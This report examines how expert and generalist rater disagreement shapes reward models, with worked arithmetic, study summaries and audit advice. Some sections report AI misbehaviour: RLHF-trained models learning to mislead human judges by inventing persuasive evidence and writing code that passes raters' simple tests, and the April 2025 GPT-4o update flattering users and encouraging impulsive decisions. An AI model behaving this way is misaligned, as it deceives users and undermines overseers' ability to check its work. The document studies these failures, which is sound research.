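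Checking a fact helps only if raters do it and the fact decides the label. Two engineers can agree that one program runs faster but disagree about whether speed matters. They may also mean different things by speed. When Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 pairs by hand, they found GPT-5 sometimes favoured the program that was faster on average, while an engineer might consider the worst case. Average and worst-case speed are both facts about a program, but which one matters depends on what the program is for.

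Expert agreement may depend more on the difficulty of the individual item than on the subject. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, pairs of experts classifying texts agreed 93% of the time when language models classified the text consistently, but only 60% of the time when the models disagreed with one another.

### Is disagreement information or noise?

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong, because an item may have more than one reasonable label. They may also disagree because the text is ambiguous or the guidelines are vague. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) turns this idea into a method that measures the quality of items, labels and workers separately. It presents the method as an alternative to both majority votes and reliance on experts.

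Barbara Plank uses the term "human label variation" to avoid implying that every difference is an error. Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile call for a "perspectivist" approach, in which developers keep individual labels instead of reducing them to one. The HealthBench results give this view some support, because disagreement helped to identify conversations that lacked context, a problem that a majority label would have hidden.

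The opposing view is that variation between professionals is often a defect. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide this variation into differences in people's general strictness, differences in how each person reacts to particular cases, and changes in a person's judgement from one occasion to another. Borgohain and Mariathas applied these categories to HealthBench and found that physicians' general strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgements and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% combines reactions to particular cases with changes between occasions.

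One side would call those particular reactions noise, and the other would call them a perspective. A reaction has to be fairly stable to count as a perspective, and we can't tell whether these were, because no HealthBench physician judged the same case twice. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined borderline slides agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent about chatbot responses, much of their disagreement doesn't reflect settled views.

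Developers who keep the individual labels can investigate this later. Doing so doesn't commit them to treating every dissenting label as a viewpoint.

### The case for experts

An error that users can't see won't affect which response they prefer. Someone who is told the wrong drug dose in a clear, friendly answer may still like the answer. The harm may come months later, and the person may never connect it with the answer. Expert A described a response that reassures someone, feels supportive and delays treatment for years. A clinician who has seen this happen to many patients can object on behalf of users who can't recognize the problem themselves.

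Disagreement among experts weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. Two doctors who disagree about which of two safe treatments is better can still both reject a third that would kill the patient. But a developer can't just defer to experts when they apply different standards. Expert A judged that most of the responses set adequate boundaries and Expert C judged that almost none did, so a developer who hired only one of them would reach a conclusion that depended on which one it hired.

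Experts are also more reliable on some questions than others. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of many studies in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. A psychiatrist's opinion about which response would prevent a suicide therefore deserves less deference than their opinion about which drugs are dangerous to combine.

### The case for users

A response is better or worse for a particular user, and experts have to guess things that the user knows, such as what they have already tried, how much they understand and what tone they can tolerate. In the earlier comparison of empathic conversations, crowdworkers often came closer than experts to the recipients' ratings. If a reader enjoys a story that novelists dislike, the novelists' label is no more correct than the reader's.

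A crowdworker judging a stranger's conversation isn't its user, though, and neither is a psychiatrist, so this is not an argument for hiring generalists. Jafari and colleagues say a panel of psychiatrists leaves out the knowledge of patients, carers, peer support specialists and community health workers.

People may later regret what they preferred at the time, and some responses affect people who never see them. Advice about driving after a few drinks, for example, affects everyone else on the road, so the user's satisfaction is a poor measure of its quality.

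### The case for dividing the question

A developer could instead ask experts whether a response is correct and safe, and ask users about its length, tone and format, so that each group judges only what it is in a position to know. Similarly, a surgeon estimates the risks of an operation, and the patient decides whether the likely relief is worth them. Splitting the questions can also raise agreement, as it did among the crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately.

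Some questions that seem to need an expert may only need good instructions. In three sets of texts, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found no sign that human coders disagreed more with the original experts' labels than with one another. This may not hold for preference labels, which rarely come with such detailed criteria.

The line between correctness and style is often unclear. Whether a response should say that it comes from an AI is a matter of neither medical fact nor taste, though anyone can check whether it does. Length is a matter of taste in travel advice, but in an emergency a long answer may make the instruction to call an ambulance easy to miss. A pharmacologist can say that leaving out a warning raises the risk of a side effect from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, but that knowledge isn't enough to decide whether a shorter, clearer answer is worth the extra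 risk.

Dividing the question between experts and users is still the most convincing of these positions, because it doesn't require experts to know what users want or users to detect errors they can't see. But it needs a separate rule for acceptable risk. Experts can estimate the risk, and the people who would bear it have a strong claim to help decide how much is acceptable.

### What can outside evidence settle?

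Raters can sometimes settle a dispute by testing who is right, without deferring to an authority. For example, mathematicians can run a formal proof through a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. If the proof passes, they no longer need to argue about whether the conclusion follows. They may still disagree about whether the formal statement captures the original problem, or about which of two valid proofs is easier to learn from.

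A test suite, a set of inputs with known correct outputs, does a similar job for code. It can show that a program fails, but passing shows only that the program works on the inputs tested. In Mokhova and colleagues' data, both programs in a pair solved the problem, so such tests would rarely separate them. Other evidence might separate them. For example, a researcher could partly test claims about readability by giving each version to engineers who have never seen it and timing how long they take to fix a bug.

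Patient outcomes are much harder to use. One person's recovery proves little, since they might have recovered anyway. A researcher would have to assign users at random to two styles of response and follow them for months. Suppose 20% of users seek professional help after one style and 22% after the other. The trial would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would show which style works better on average, but not which of two particular responses a rater should have preferred.

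Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure. Expert A might count injuries, while Expert B might count how many people sought help. If a trial showed that one style of response led to fewer injuries but also to fewer people seeking help, the two psychiatrists could accept the results and still prefer different responses.

Where no such test exists, developers can still check whether raters repeat their answers, read the question in the same way and keep their view after learning the same facts. If raters pass all these checks and still disagree, there may be no correct label for a majority vote or an average to recover. For example, averaging Expert A's 4 for boundaries with Expert C's 2 gives a 3. In the scoring guide, a 3 describes a response that has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist thought the response fitted that description.

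## What does a reward model learn when its raters disagree?

A reward model gives each response a single score, so training turns conflicting labels into one ranking whether or not anyone has decided which raters are right. Most developers fit the scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores *r*A and *r*B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is:

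P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*B − *r*A))

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the prediction is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the prediction is 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss. For each label, the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. A prediction of 88% for A costs 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B. If a share *p* of raters choose A, the average loss is:

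−*p* log P − (1 − *p*) log(1 − P)

This is smallest when P equals *p*, which happens when the gap *r*A − *r*B equals log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds of choosing A. If 80% of raters choose A, the ideal gap is 1.39. The gap therefore reflects how often raters prefer A, which can differ from how much better A is. If every rater prefers A, even slightly, the ideal gap is infinite, and developers have to limit it by penalising large scores or stopping training early.

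### Random error and shared error

Suppose attentive raters would choose A 90% of the time, which gives a score gap of 2.20. If 40% of the labels come from people who click at random, A's share falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, and the gap falls to 1.05. Random clicks pull A's share towards 50% but can't push it below that, so with enough labels A still gets the higher score.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct an error that most raters share. On the hard pairs of programs in the earlier example, 90% of generalists chose the tidy program that didn't work. The gap that best fits their labels, the working program's score minus the tidy one's, is −2.20. With 100 labels, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2.85 to −1.54. With 10,000 labels it runs from −2.26 to −2.13, so the extra labels only make the estimate of the wrong gap more precise. The error also affects new pairs,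 because a reward model learns which features of a response predict the labels. If tidiness predicts them, tidy programs that nobody has rated will get high scores too.

### Mixing experts and generalists

Suppose experts choose A over B 90% of the time and generalists choose it 30% of the time. If experts supply 20% of the labels, A wins 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of them. The ideal gap between A's reward and B's is then log(0.42/0.58) = −0.32, so the reward model scores B higher.

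| Share of labels from experts | Labels for A | Gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −0.85 |
| 20% | 42% | −0.32 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
| Half | 60% | 0.41 |
| All | 90% | 2.20 |

A gets the higher score only if experts supply more than a third of the labels. That threshold depends on how often each pool chooses A. If generalists chose A only 10% of the time, experts would have to supply more than half.

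A gap of −0.32 correctly predicts the next label drawn from this mixture of raters, but it is far too low for experts and too high for generalists. If the developer hired a different mix of experts and generalists, the same two responses would get different scores, even though no rater had changed their mind.

Taking a majority vote before training makes the result more lopsided. If five raters drawn from this mixture label each such pair, A wins the majority only 35% of the time, and the gap becomes −0.61. The reward model learns nothing from the outvoted labels, whichever pool they came from.

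### How a reward model ranks several responses

Pooling labels can have stranger effects when there are more than two responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. It could be the rater's income, mood or instructions, or whether the rater is an expert.

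They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such labels ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule. In their version, a response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response. When the loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over all its opponents, equals its real average win rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering that response's score would reduce the loss further. A response that wins more often on average therefore gets a higher score, regardless of which raters prefer it.

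Suppose raters compare three answers to a question about combining two drugs. Answer A is correct but blunt, B is friendly with a small error, and C is friendly with a serious error. Experts supply 60% of the labels and rank the answers A, B, C. Generalists supply the other 40% and rank them B, C, A.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
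| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the other answers head to head, and experts are in the majority, but B gets the highest score. With A's score set to 0, B's is 0.31 and C's is −1.24. The reward model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, but B actually beats A 40% of the time. B scores highest because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer had left C out of the data, A would have come first.

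Borda count doesn't consistently help or harm experts. If generalists supplied 60% of the labels and the two groups swapped rankings, the experts' first choice would win even though experts were the minority. In the original example, experts could also make A win by all falsely labelling C as better than B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of Borda count in elections.

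The proof assumes unlimited labels, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real projects meet none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting theory in machine learning, adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of outputs, and the outputs that raters compare change during training. The ranking can therefore change as responses are compared with different rivals.

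### When disagreement is more than noise

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if the hidden context adds independent random noise of the same kind to every response, the reward model normally ranks responses by their average value to raters. Noise from ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition.

Expertise doesn't fit this description, because experts and generalists differ much more about some responses than about others. In one simulation, the researchers gave each response a quality between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, all raters valued a response at its quality. Above 0.8, half the raters valued it at twice its quality and half valued it at zero, so its average value still equaled its quality. The learned scores closely followed Borda count, a response's average win rate, which falls from about 90% just below 0.8 to 45% just above it. The reward model therefore ranks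 a divisive response below many that raters value less on average.

Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake for each rater. The researchers imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher. Reading about the grant would take the majority a few seconds, but the information might decide whether a poorer student can afford college. Likewise, a doctor's vote against a dangerous dose counts the same as another rater's vote for a livelier opening sentence.

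Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when context is hidden, no algorithm can always rank responses by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. For example, two populations can produce identical labels although the minority cares intensely in one and hardly at all in the other.

### Learning a range of scores

As a remedy, they propose that the reward model predict a range of values for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that the labels depend on something missing from the model's input. They tested this on Anthropic's published dataset, in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Combining the halves hides which criterion each rater applied, much as combining expert and generalist pools hides which raters were experts.

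The test used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. A standard reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher than a safe one on 52% of these prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so on 4%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. One trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful response higher on 25%.

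Predicting a range of scores helped only when the researchers used the low end of the range. The best version scored the harmful response higher on 32% of prompts when they used its average score, but on only 13% when they used the low end, with the same accuracy on helpfulness. Using the low end worked because the two kinds of label conflicted on these harmful responses.

The same method would lower the score of any response on which experts and generalists disagree, including a correct one that generalists dislike. It would not correct an error that all the raters share, because their labels would agree.

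### How reward models score contested pairs

A Bradley–Terry model could in principle reflect disagreement between raters by giving the two responses in a contested pair similar scores. To test whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained models based on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either MultiPref or HelpSteer2, then used them to score 500 unseen pairs from the same dataset.

One HelpSteer2 model, trained to predict helpfulness scores on a five-point scale, scored the two responses in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. The average gap was 1.34 points when raters clearly preferred opposite responses and 0.86 when most of them recorded a tie. The gap for pairs with clear but opposite preferences was therefore closer to the gap for pairs with an agreed winner than to the gap for ties.

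Training on every individual label instead of majority labels made Bradley–Terry models less confident on all kinds of pairs. On MultiPref, the average predicted probability for the preferred response fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% on ties.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how well each model identified contested pairs, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair receives a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a smaller gap between the two responses' rewards as a sign of disagreement.

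| Reward model, MultiPref | Accuracy on raters' choices | AUROC for contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| Nemotron, a larger public model | 63.8% | 0.400 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 |

Zhang and colleagues designed the last model, which predicts an average score and a variance for each response. From these it calculates how likely a rater is to record a tie, a slight preference or a clear one, and training matches those probabilities to the raters' labels. The model improved AUROC by 0.16 over the ordinary model without losing accuracy.

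A detector with an AUROC of 0.615 is still weak, since it puts a contested pair and an uncontested pair in the wrong order 38% of the time. The ordinary models' scores were also more informative than the table suggests. A value below 0.5 means that contested pairs tended to have *larger* score gaps. Treating a large gap as the warning sign would give Nemotron an AUROC of 0.600, almost as good as the new method. The gaps may be larger because the responses in contested pairs differ more, as when one complies with a request and the other refuses.

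Perhaps no model could do much better on these labels. Some pairs are contested only because one of four raters made a mistake, and a model can't predict that from the responses.

### Do better models of disagreement give better scores?

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found that comparisons alone can't show how widely raters' scores are spread. If two responses have average scores of 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that raters will prefer the first 76% of the time. Doubling both averages and both standard deviations gives the same prediction, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish the two cases.

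They solved this by adding two labels for each response, which record whether it passes a low bar and a high bar. The percentages of people who think it passes each bar are enough to determine its average and standard deviation. For example, if the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of people think a response passes the low bar and 16% think it passes the high one, its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the percentages are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

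In their experiments, however, Fang and colleagues took these extra labels from an existing reward model or from LLM judges rather than from people. When they trained small reward models on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for a standard model, 73.2% for one with variances alone, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with the extra labels. The gain may have come largely from what the outside models had already learned about good responses. A fairer test would give the same outside scores to the standard model. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the standard model scored 59.3% and one version with the extra labels scored 58.2%.

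The researchers also used the reward models to train a small language model. Its quality held up throughout training with the new method, but soon declined with the reward model trained on majority labels and with the one that learned variances from comparisons alone. Another reward model scored its outputs, so the result doesn't show whether people would have noticed the difference.

Agreement can also indicate how strong a preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model to score the two responses in a MultiPref pair further apart when more of the four raters agreed. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 3.0 percentage points higher than a Bradley–Terry model's, and it matched that model's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the raters' own labels of "clearly" or "slightly" better instead of agreement raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.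 The method suits random errors well because unanimous labels are less likely to be slips, but if all the raters made the same mistake on a pair, it would backfire by giving that pair the largest gap in scores.

### Does agreement between raters cap a model's accuracy?

The 16 experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues agreed with one another 71.4% of the time, which the researchers call a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Their system, which writes scoring criteria for each question, picked the experts' preferred report 65.7% of the time, and they conclude that it closed most of the gap to that bound.

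A reward model can match an expert more often than two experts match each other, because both experts make mistakes. Suppose one report in each pair is better and every expert independently picks it with probability *a*. Two experts agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which equals 71.4% when *a* is about 83%. A model that always picked the better report would match a single expert about 83% of the time.

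The labels in this test were majority votes. If each of three experts is right 83% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time, so a perfect model would score 92%. The system's score was 73% of the way from guessing to 71.4%, but only 37% of the way from guessing to 92%.

The cap does hold when experts all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. Suppose they all agree on 42.8% of pairs. Two experts still agree 71.4% of the time, but no model can predict the random choices, so the best possible score is also 71.4%, whether the label comes from one expert or from three.

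Real data probably falls somewhere between these cases. When raters judge independently and must pick one of two options, the best possible match with a single rater is at least as high as the agreement between two raters. For Lv and colleagues' experts, the best possible match with a single rater lies between 71.4% and 83%, and with the majority of three raters it lies between 71.4% and 92%. The published agreement rate can't narrow these ranges. The share of unanimous labels can't either, because with three raters and two options it follows from the agreement rate. Collecting ten labels on each of a few hundred pairs would help by showing whether votes tend to split evenly or 8 to 2.

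Agreement among raters limits how accurate they can be on average. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, provided that one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The average agreement includes each rater's perfect agreement with themselves, which matters little in a large pool. With 71.4% agreement, raters in a large pool could average at most about 85% accuracy. A model trained on their labels could be more accurate, because training on many labels can average out the raters' random errors.

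Another common estimate of the ceiling compares individuals with the group. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) repeatedly picked one person's answer for each item, measured how well those answers matched the combined human answers, and averaged the results. Its appendix warns that models may exceed the estimate. Lv and colleagues report that all three of their experts agreed on 57.8% of labels. On the rest, two of the three matched the majority, so an individual matched it about 86% of the time overall. That figure overstates how well individuals match the group, because each expert's own vote helped decide the majority.

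When raters share the same errors, the best model can agree with them less often than they agree with one another. In the earlier example with 100 pairs of programs, generalists agreed with one another 89% of the time. A model that always picked the better program would match a generalist 78% of the time, while a model that wrongly picked the tidy programs on the hard pairs would match 94% of the time. A developer who treated agreement with generalists as accuracy would choose the worse model.

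### What happens when a model trains on approval

Errors in a reward model matter more once a developer uses it to train a language model, because training favors high-scoring responses. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's real quality and an undeserved bonus for a confident tone, and that the two vary independently and by the same amount. If a developer generates 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and confidence. If training can change tone more easily than quality, most of the gain in score may come from tone.

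In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model makes its mistakes harder for people to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. The story answers were judged by 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, who had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each.

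The researchers used two reward models for the stories, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one on judgements of this task. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple checks the students tended to run.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
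| Stories, task judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and the program model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

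Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

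When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the human study. In another run with the new model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen told them that the reward model wasn't given the full story because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that Wen and colleagues' paper didn't mention the restriction.

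The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. It is better evidence about an extreme case, in which the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is true and the model can increase it only by writing more persuasively. Reward models trained on ratings from generalists who can't check the claims may have a similar problem, though rarely to the same degree.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

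A real product gave clearer evidence that approval can mislead a developer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

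OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, which a user quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

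The arithmetic resembles that of the mixed pool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores it 2 points below. The flattering response wins when user feedback makes up more than a third of the total. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or separate tests of each change. Memory of past conversations may also have contributed to the flattery in some cases.

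Before the release, the usual measurements looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers, who were experienced model designers, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. The company had no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this "the wrong call".

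The users in the trial judged replies to their own messages, unlike typical generalist raters. The flattery was aimed at them, and a paid stranger reading the same conversation might have found it excessive. The case therefore shows that user approval and expert judgement can differ, but it is weak evidence about how crowdworkers would have labelled the same responses.

It is also hard to tell from one release how much weight the testers' doubts deserved. OpenAI had made several earlier updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, and it hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about one that turned out to be fine. Their warning in April would have been uninformative if they had raised similar doubts about every update, but it should probably have stopped the launch if it was the only one they had raised.

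## What should a project do when its experts and generalists disagree?

A project should find out why its experts and generalists disagree before it pays for a remedy. Extra labels reduce only random error, and expert labels may reflect the experts' tastes instead of the users'.

### Five checks, in order

The project can start by having both experts and generalists relabel some comparisons a week later, without seeing their earlier answers. If raters often contradict themselves, later figures will mean little until the project reduces that inconsistency, for example by allowing ties or shortening sessions.

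The project should next check how well raters agree within each pool. People who repeat their own choices but disagree with their colleagues may be reading the question differently or may want different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends running a small pilot and examining each disagreement to see whether it came from a mistake, an unclear instruction or a personal judgement. Better instructions can fix mistakes and ambiguity, but they shouldn't force agreement on personal judgements. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who aimed for high agreement when classifying television programmes by violence. They ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

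The project can then use normalised cross-kappa to compare the pools with the noise removed. If the value is clearly below 1, the pools differ, and the project needs to find out on which criteria. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) shows how, although it compares experts with GPT-4 instead of with generalists. Dietitians and GPT-4 picked the same response on 80% of questions about professional standards but only 55% of those about clarity. These percentages are rough because there were only about ten questions per criterion, but the written explanations support them. GPT-4 often treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts preferred short answers that a patient could absorb.

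The last check is to compare a sample of labels with outside evidence, for example by running the code or looking up the drug dose. The sample should include comparisons on which experts and generalists agree, because both groups can make the same error. Checking facts costs more than collecting preferences, and *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget between the two. If a preference label costs 1 unit, or 10 with a verified outcome, a budget of 1,000 units could buy 50 verified labels and 500 ordinary ones.

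| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Raters contradict their own earlier labels | Random error, or no real preference | Allow ties, shorten sessions, collect more labels |
| Raters are consistent but disagree within a pool | Unclear instructions or different tastes | Rewrite the instructions, then keep each rater's labels |
| Normalised cross-kappa is near 1 | Little difference between the pools' average views | Use the cheaper pool, but check for errors that both share |
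| Pools differ on facts, and the evidence supports the experts | Generalists lack knowledge or time | Send those items to experts, or give generalists better help |
| Pools differ on facts, and the evidence supports the generalists | Experts are out of date or judging something else | Correct the experts' instructions |
| Pools differ on length, tone or format | Different tastes | Ask the people who will use the model |

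### How many comparisons does an audit need?

To estimate a reversal rate of 9% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a project needs about 790 comparisons that both pools have labelled:

1.96² × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.02² = 787

About 200 comparisons would estimate the rate to within 4 points. Both figures hold only if the comparisons are independent, so a project needs more comparisons if a few raters supply most of the labels.

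The number also depends on which comparisons count. Jha's 9.2% covers only comparisons on which each pool was unanimous. These make up just over a quarter of MultiPref, so to find 790 of them, a project would have to collect four labels on each of about 2,900 comparisons.

An audit of 790 comparisons may also be too small to show whether the reversals exceed chance. The regrouping control uses only comparisons on which the four raters split two against two. If each rater is 80% accurate and can't record ties, about 15% of comparisons, or about 120 of the 790, will split this way. The project could then estimate the share of even splits that are reversals to within about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a share of 50% from the one third expected by chance, but not a share of 38%.

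Most of the cost comes from the experts. If each label takes ten minutes, two expert labels on each of 790 comparisons would take 263 hours. That would cost about $66,000 at $250 an hour, the rate that *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, offered its experts. Two generalist labels per comparison would cost about $3,200 at the $12 an hour that Szymanski and colleagues paid. It makes sense to start with 200 comparisons and continue only if the gap looks large enough to change a decision.

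### Sending only some items to experts

A project can spend less on experts by having them label only the items that need them. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a router that accepts a label from a cheap source when that source's estimated uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise sends the item to an expert. The router learns which source to use for each item by minimising the expected cost. *CrowdAgent* (2025) similarly gives most items to language models and the ambiguous ones to people. On one dataset it reached 88.45% accuracy at a much lower cost than human labelling, under every pricing scheme tested.

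Routers like these work well when uncertainty predicts error, but they are much less useful when raters make the same mistake. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 pairs of programs are hard, and in those pairs most generalists choose the tidy program that doesn't work. Suppose two generalists label every pair and the project sends their disagreements to an expert who is right 95% of the time. The expert sees about 11 pairs, fewer than four of them hard. Accuracy rises only from 78% to 83%, because the generalists agree on the wrong answer for most of the hard pairs.

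If the project could send all 20 hard pairs to the expert, accuracy would rise to 95%. It can't identify each hard pair in advance, but an audit may show that they are mostly of one kind, such as programs that handle dates. Sending all pairs of that kind to the expert would then catch errors that are missed when only disputed pairs are sent. This requires nine more expert labels per 100 pairs and a periodic audit, since a new model may make different mistakes.

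### Asking about correctness and style separately

*Multimodal RewardBench* offers a practical way to separate correctness from preference. For some categories, experts judged whether each of two responses was correct and which one they preferred. If only one was correct, that response counted as better, whatever the experts preferred. If both or neither were correct, their preference decided. A friendly tone could therefore decide between two accurate answers, but it couldn't outweigh a factual error.

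After several pilots, the researchers rewrote the instructions to tell raters to concentrate on objective errors. The share of correctness judgements on which experts were unanimous rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75. The raters may also have improved with practice, so the new instructions may not explain all of the increase.

This approach requires three questions per comparison instead of one, though users rather than experts can answer the preference question. The rule that correctness always takes priority is also too rigid for some requests. For example, few people would choose a dull speech over an excellent one that contains a misspelt name.

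### Rubrics written by experts

An expert can also list what a good response needs, so that a language model can check thousands of responses against the list. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each medical or scientific prompt had a *rubric*, a list of 7 to 20 weighted criteria. In one version, a language model judge decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. An essential criterion counted for 1.0, an important one for 0.7 and an optional one for 0.3. In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

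Gunjal and colleagues used the single-score version to compare sources of rubrics. They trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, scoring the answers with the physicians' rubrics.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
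| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The human rubrics did no better than those a model generated from a reference answer, even though physicians had also written the test's rubrics. The 1.1-point gap could be chance, but the result suggests that a good example answer can give the model an expert's knowledge without the expert writing criteria for every prompt. Rubrics generated without a reference answer were hardly better than comparing responses directly with a reference answer.

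In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the work differently, by having clinicians correct rubrics that a language model had drafted. This produced 7,034 examples. A model trained with them scored 33.4% on the hard part of HealthBench, higher than some much larger models, but the researchers did not compare these rubrics with ones that generalists had corrected.

Lv and colleagues object that writing rubrics for every new question is impractical at scale. They used their experts' preference labels to train a model that writes rubrics, rewarding it when a rubric ranked the preferred report higher. The experts then only have to label once, but any cue that swayed their choices can end up in the rubrics.

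Generated rubrics also need checking. In *RubricRAG* (2026), rubrics that a model wrote without examples shared little wording with human ones, and showing the model rubrics for similar questions helped. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) report that scores from their generated rubrics matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's did. This compares generators, so it doesn't show how often a generated rubric misses something an expert would consider essential. Even with expert rubrics, raters can disagree, as HealthBench's physicians did.

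### Keeping each rater's labels

Storing individual labels costs almost nothing once the project has paid for them, and several methods need them. Kaufmann and colleagues could treat agreement as a sign of preference strength only because MultiPref kept all four labels. They also tried using raters' decision time to measure preference strength, reasoning that people decide faster when one response is clearly better, but it worked poorly.

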